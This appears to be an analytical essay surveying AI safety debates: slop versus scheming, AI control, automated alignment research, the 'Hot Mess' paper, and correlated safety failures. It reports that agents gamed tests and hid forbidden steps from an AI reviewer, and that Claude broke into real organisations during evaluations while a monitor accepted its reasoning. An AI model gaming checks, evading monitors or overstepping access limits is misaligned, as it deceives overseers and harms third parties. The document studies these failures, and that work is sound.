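In all five cases, the error showed up in real-world results, the loss was limited and some correction followed. Suppose a new technology has five hidden faults, and each causes one accident before engineers find and correct it. The technology becomes safer after each accident as long as people can recover, but if they cannot recover from the first, they never correct any of the faults. Commercial aviation became much safer partly by investigating crashes, a method that cannot work if a disaster leaves nobody to investigate it.

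Wentworth assumes that a superintelligence's first serious failure would be final. More optimistic researchers expect weaker systems to fail first, in ways that people survive and learn from. This is plausible, but people often learn slowly. Five more Therac-25 overdoses followed the first, and AECL probably replaced the wrong part in its first repair. Airlines kept flying the 737 MAX for more than four months after the Lion Air crash. An early AI failure would help only if developers explained it correctly and acted on it before they built a much stronger system.

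The correction might also stop working on the stronger system. Wentworth thinks most current alignment methods would not carry over even between fairly similar kinds of AI. For example, researchers can now read much of the reasoning that a model writes down before it answers. If a future system produced as much text as a whole simulated society, researchers could read only a tiny part of it, and might learn little from it about what the system as a whole would do.

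### How much effort to spend on scheming

Wentworth directed his essay at AI control, which is research on keeping AI systems from causing disaster even if they are scheming. He thinks 2–20% is a sensible estimate of the chance that early powerful AI will scheme successfully, but he considers slop a much larger risk. Even if a system is shown not to be scheming, its research may still be wrong.

Buck Shlegeris, a leading advocate of AI control, called the essay a reasonable account of the field's limitations, but said in a reply that it did not persuade him that control should receive less than about 20% of all AI safety research effort. He argued that preventing early AI systems from escaping or sabotaging research would be valuable under a wide range of assumptions. Wentworth answered eight months later that neither of them had argued the main point of disagreement, whether scheming by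 early systems is unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems.

Their positions differ less than they seem to. Suppose scheming has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and if it doesn't, slop has a 50% chance of causing one later.

| | Total risk | Reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 10% + 90% × 50% = 55% | – |
| Risk from scheming halved | 5% + 95% × 50% = 52.5% | 2.5 |
| Risk from slop halved | 10% + 90% × 25% = 32.5% | 22.5 |

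With these invented numbers, halving the risk from slop is worth nine times as much as halving the risk from scheming. Control research would still be the better investment if it could halve the risk from scheming for less than a ninth of the cost. Its advocates believe that early systems can be controlled without any fundamental breakthrough, and nobody has made a comparable claim about slop.

### Trying AI on problems that people can check

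Another reply to Wentworth is that developers can first test an AI system on problems with checkable answers. If it keeps producing correct proofs and working experiments, they have some reason to trust it on alignment. Wentworth answered that a system could make breakthroughs in checkable fields and still produce slop in alignment. Training rewards correct answers where evaluators can recognise them, but elsewhere it rewards whatever suits the evaluators' biases, so success in checkable fields may not generalise to alignment.

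Some problems in alignment research have answers that can be checked. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked AI agents to reduce ten known faults in small language models, including deception and making up facts. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on one processor and compared scores on several tests.

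The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger, which is some evidence against Wentworth's view that current methods rarely carry over. But when the agents optimised for only one test, the improvement did not generalise.

Twenty-eight experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison was uneven because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the AI's score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it probably included some luck.

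Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method so that random variation might raise its score, much as scientists may repeat an analysis until the result is significant. Others built training data to imitate the tests or hid a forbidden step from the reviewer. The true rate of cheating could be higher, because the reviewer that approved the agents' code was also Claude Opus 4.8 and may have missed the same problems they did.

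These results show that AI can already do useful alignment research when people can define success in advance. They do not refute Wentworth, because Chen and colleagues chose problems that existing tests could measure, and no such test exists for whether a superintelligence would be safe.

### Resilience and ordinary safety practice

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the assumption that one AI failure is likely to be final. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new technology and adapt to it. They expect companies to let an AI system make critical decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important work. They recommend building society's resilience, meaning its ability to limit the damage from failures and recover from them, along with familiar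 safeguards such as monitoring, limited permissions and automatic shutdown.

The precedents support the safeguards more than they support the expectation about reliability. The Therac-20's interlocks protected patients from an error that nobody had noticed, and an AI safeguard could do the same if it didn't depend on anyone understanding the system. But a good record in less important work is weak evidence about what a system will do in new conditions. The Therac-25's software had been in use for years when the machine injured its first patient, and the update behind Microsoft's email outage of November 2026 had run worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

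The disagreement with Wentworth is mainly about how much power a single system could gain before anyone noticed a problem. If other people and systems could still contain it, resilience would work much as it does elsewhere. Otherwise, the barriers would have to work the first time. The older cases can't settle this because none involved a machine that could respond to an attempt to switch it off.

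### Disasters that need no superintelligence

*The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (2026) adds a third route to disaster besides scheming and slop. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.) It argues that moderately superhuman AI could defeat humanity because people respond badly, even if the AI doesn't try to hide what it is doing. For example, governments might order companies to drop safety measures, or companies might reject a safeguard because it raises costs by 2%.

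One of the essay's examples is a clear honest error. At OpenAI, a code change accidentally reversed the sign of the reward used to train a language model. The people rating its answers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the reversed reward taught the model to produce as much of it as possible. The team was asleep and noticed only when training had finished. More diligent raters would have made the problem worse, because every low score became a strong reward.

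Most of the essay's scenarios are harder to call honest errors, because someone who ignores a clear warning or knowingly helps a dangerous system is at least negligent. A commenter objected that without superintelligence, AI is much less likely to kill everyone. A smaller disaster might destroy the chip factories and research laboratories that AI development needs, stopping it before the technology became more dangerous. The precedents make it plausible that people would ignore warnings, but they offer little evidence that this alone could cause a disaster from which humanity never recovered.

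### Whether AI fails consistently

The "Hot Mess" paper by Hägele and colleagues asks whether capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. It separates a model's error into bias, the distance of its average answer from the correct one, and variance, the spread between attempts:

error = bias² + variance

The paper calls the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence". Suppose the correct answer to a question is 10:

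| Answers in four attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 14, 14, 14 | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| 10, 14, 10, 14 | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| 6, 14, 6, 14 | 0 | 16 | 100% |

Hägele and colleagues used related formulas for multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. They generally collected at least 30 answers to each question from models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini. Error-incoherence rose with longer reasoning even among attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy.

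Averaging several answers divided the variance by the number of answers but left bias unchanged. If half of a model's error comes from variance and half from bias, averaging 32 answers leaves about 52% of the original error, with 50% from bias and 50%/32, or about 2%, from variance.

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case (and the blog post is worse)*, objects that error-incoherence is a ratio and so cannot support the paper's prediction that future AI failures will resemble industrial accidents. In the example above, a model that alternated between 9.9 and 10.1 would also score 100%, although its errors are tiny. A very capable system could therefore have high error-incoherence and still pursue a harmful goal effectively. RobertM adds that larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the experiments.

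A reply on the paper's behalf accepted some of these points. It said that "coherence" was a confusing name for the consistency of errors across attempts, and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligence.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the result about longer reasoning, because a long argument may justify more of the possible answers to a question than a short one can. If so, the variation could come from the questions and not from anything particular to the models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that error-incoherence combines several kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

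Even if the finding is right, it provides little reassurance about slop. The experiments in which bias could be measured used tasks with known targets, while Wentworth worries about work that nobody can easily score. Errors that training has favoured would tend to recur, so they would count as bias. Hägele and colleagues worry that errors from a badly chosen training goal could dominate as models improve.

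### Safety tests with an open internet connection

People have already made serious honest errors while testing the safety of AI. In 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude models simulated hacking exercises, built by an outside company, Irregular, and told them they had no internet access. They did have access, because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the setup. In a few cases, Claude broke into the systems of real organisations.

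Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed in July that its own models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic found three incidents, the earliest from April. The two affected organisations it managed to contact had not noticed anything. Anthropic said it could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely by checking every route to the internet beforehand, watching the tests as they ran or reading the records more thoroughly.

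Several protections depended on the same false belief. Anthropic had left out the usual safeguards against misuse to measure what the models could do, assuming that the closed environment made this safe. The instructions to the models repeated the mistake. AECL had similarly left out hardware interlocks because it trusted the software, but Anthropic had a good reason to test without safeguards.

Anthropic also had to correct its first explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concluded that Claude had acted recklessly and had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing. The company said it had relied too heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. When it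 tested a new monitor on the records, the monitor missed the most serious incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. By then, Anthropic had found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed.

The human error in this case was honest and followed a familiar pattern, in which people shared an assumption and nobody tested it. The damage was limited, and Anthropic published its findings and arranged an independent investigation. But its usual checks before release had not shown that a model might behave this badly, and the first incident went undetected for about seven months. With a much more capable system, Anthropic might not have had that long to discover the problem.

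### Safety techniques that fail together

AI developers hope to combine several imperfect safety techniques so that one works when another fails. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives an example with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail is 0.1¹⁰, or one in 10 billion, if they fail independently, but 10% if they always fail together.

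Dung and Mai checked seven techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a model that pretends to be aligned during training. They found that three techniques that are easy to add to today's models share almost all their weaknesses: training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and having a weaker AI system supervise a stronger one. Six of the seven techniques could fail if a model behaved well in training but generalized dangerously to new situations.

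The exception was "Scientist AI", a proposed system that would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. It would probably be less capable than ordinary models for some time, so companies have little commercial reason to build it. Dung and Mai also suggest combining debate between AI systems with direct changes to a model's internal representations. Debate might expose a deceptive model, and the two techniques have mostly different weaknesses.

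This analysis is based on argument rather than measured failure rates. It leaves out monitoring and safety evaluations, which may fail for other reasons.

Safety tests that share a weakness can mislead developers even when every test result is correct. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. A safe model passes every test, and a dangerous one has a 50% chance of passing each. If the model passes five independent tests, there is about a 3% chance that it is dangerous. But if the tests are so similar that a dangerous model that passes one will pass them all, the chance is 33%. A developer who treated those five tests as independent would underestimate the probability that the model is dangerous by a factor of 11.
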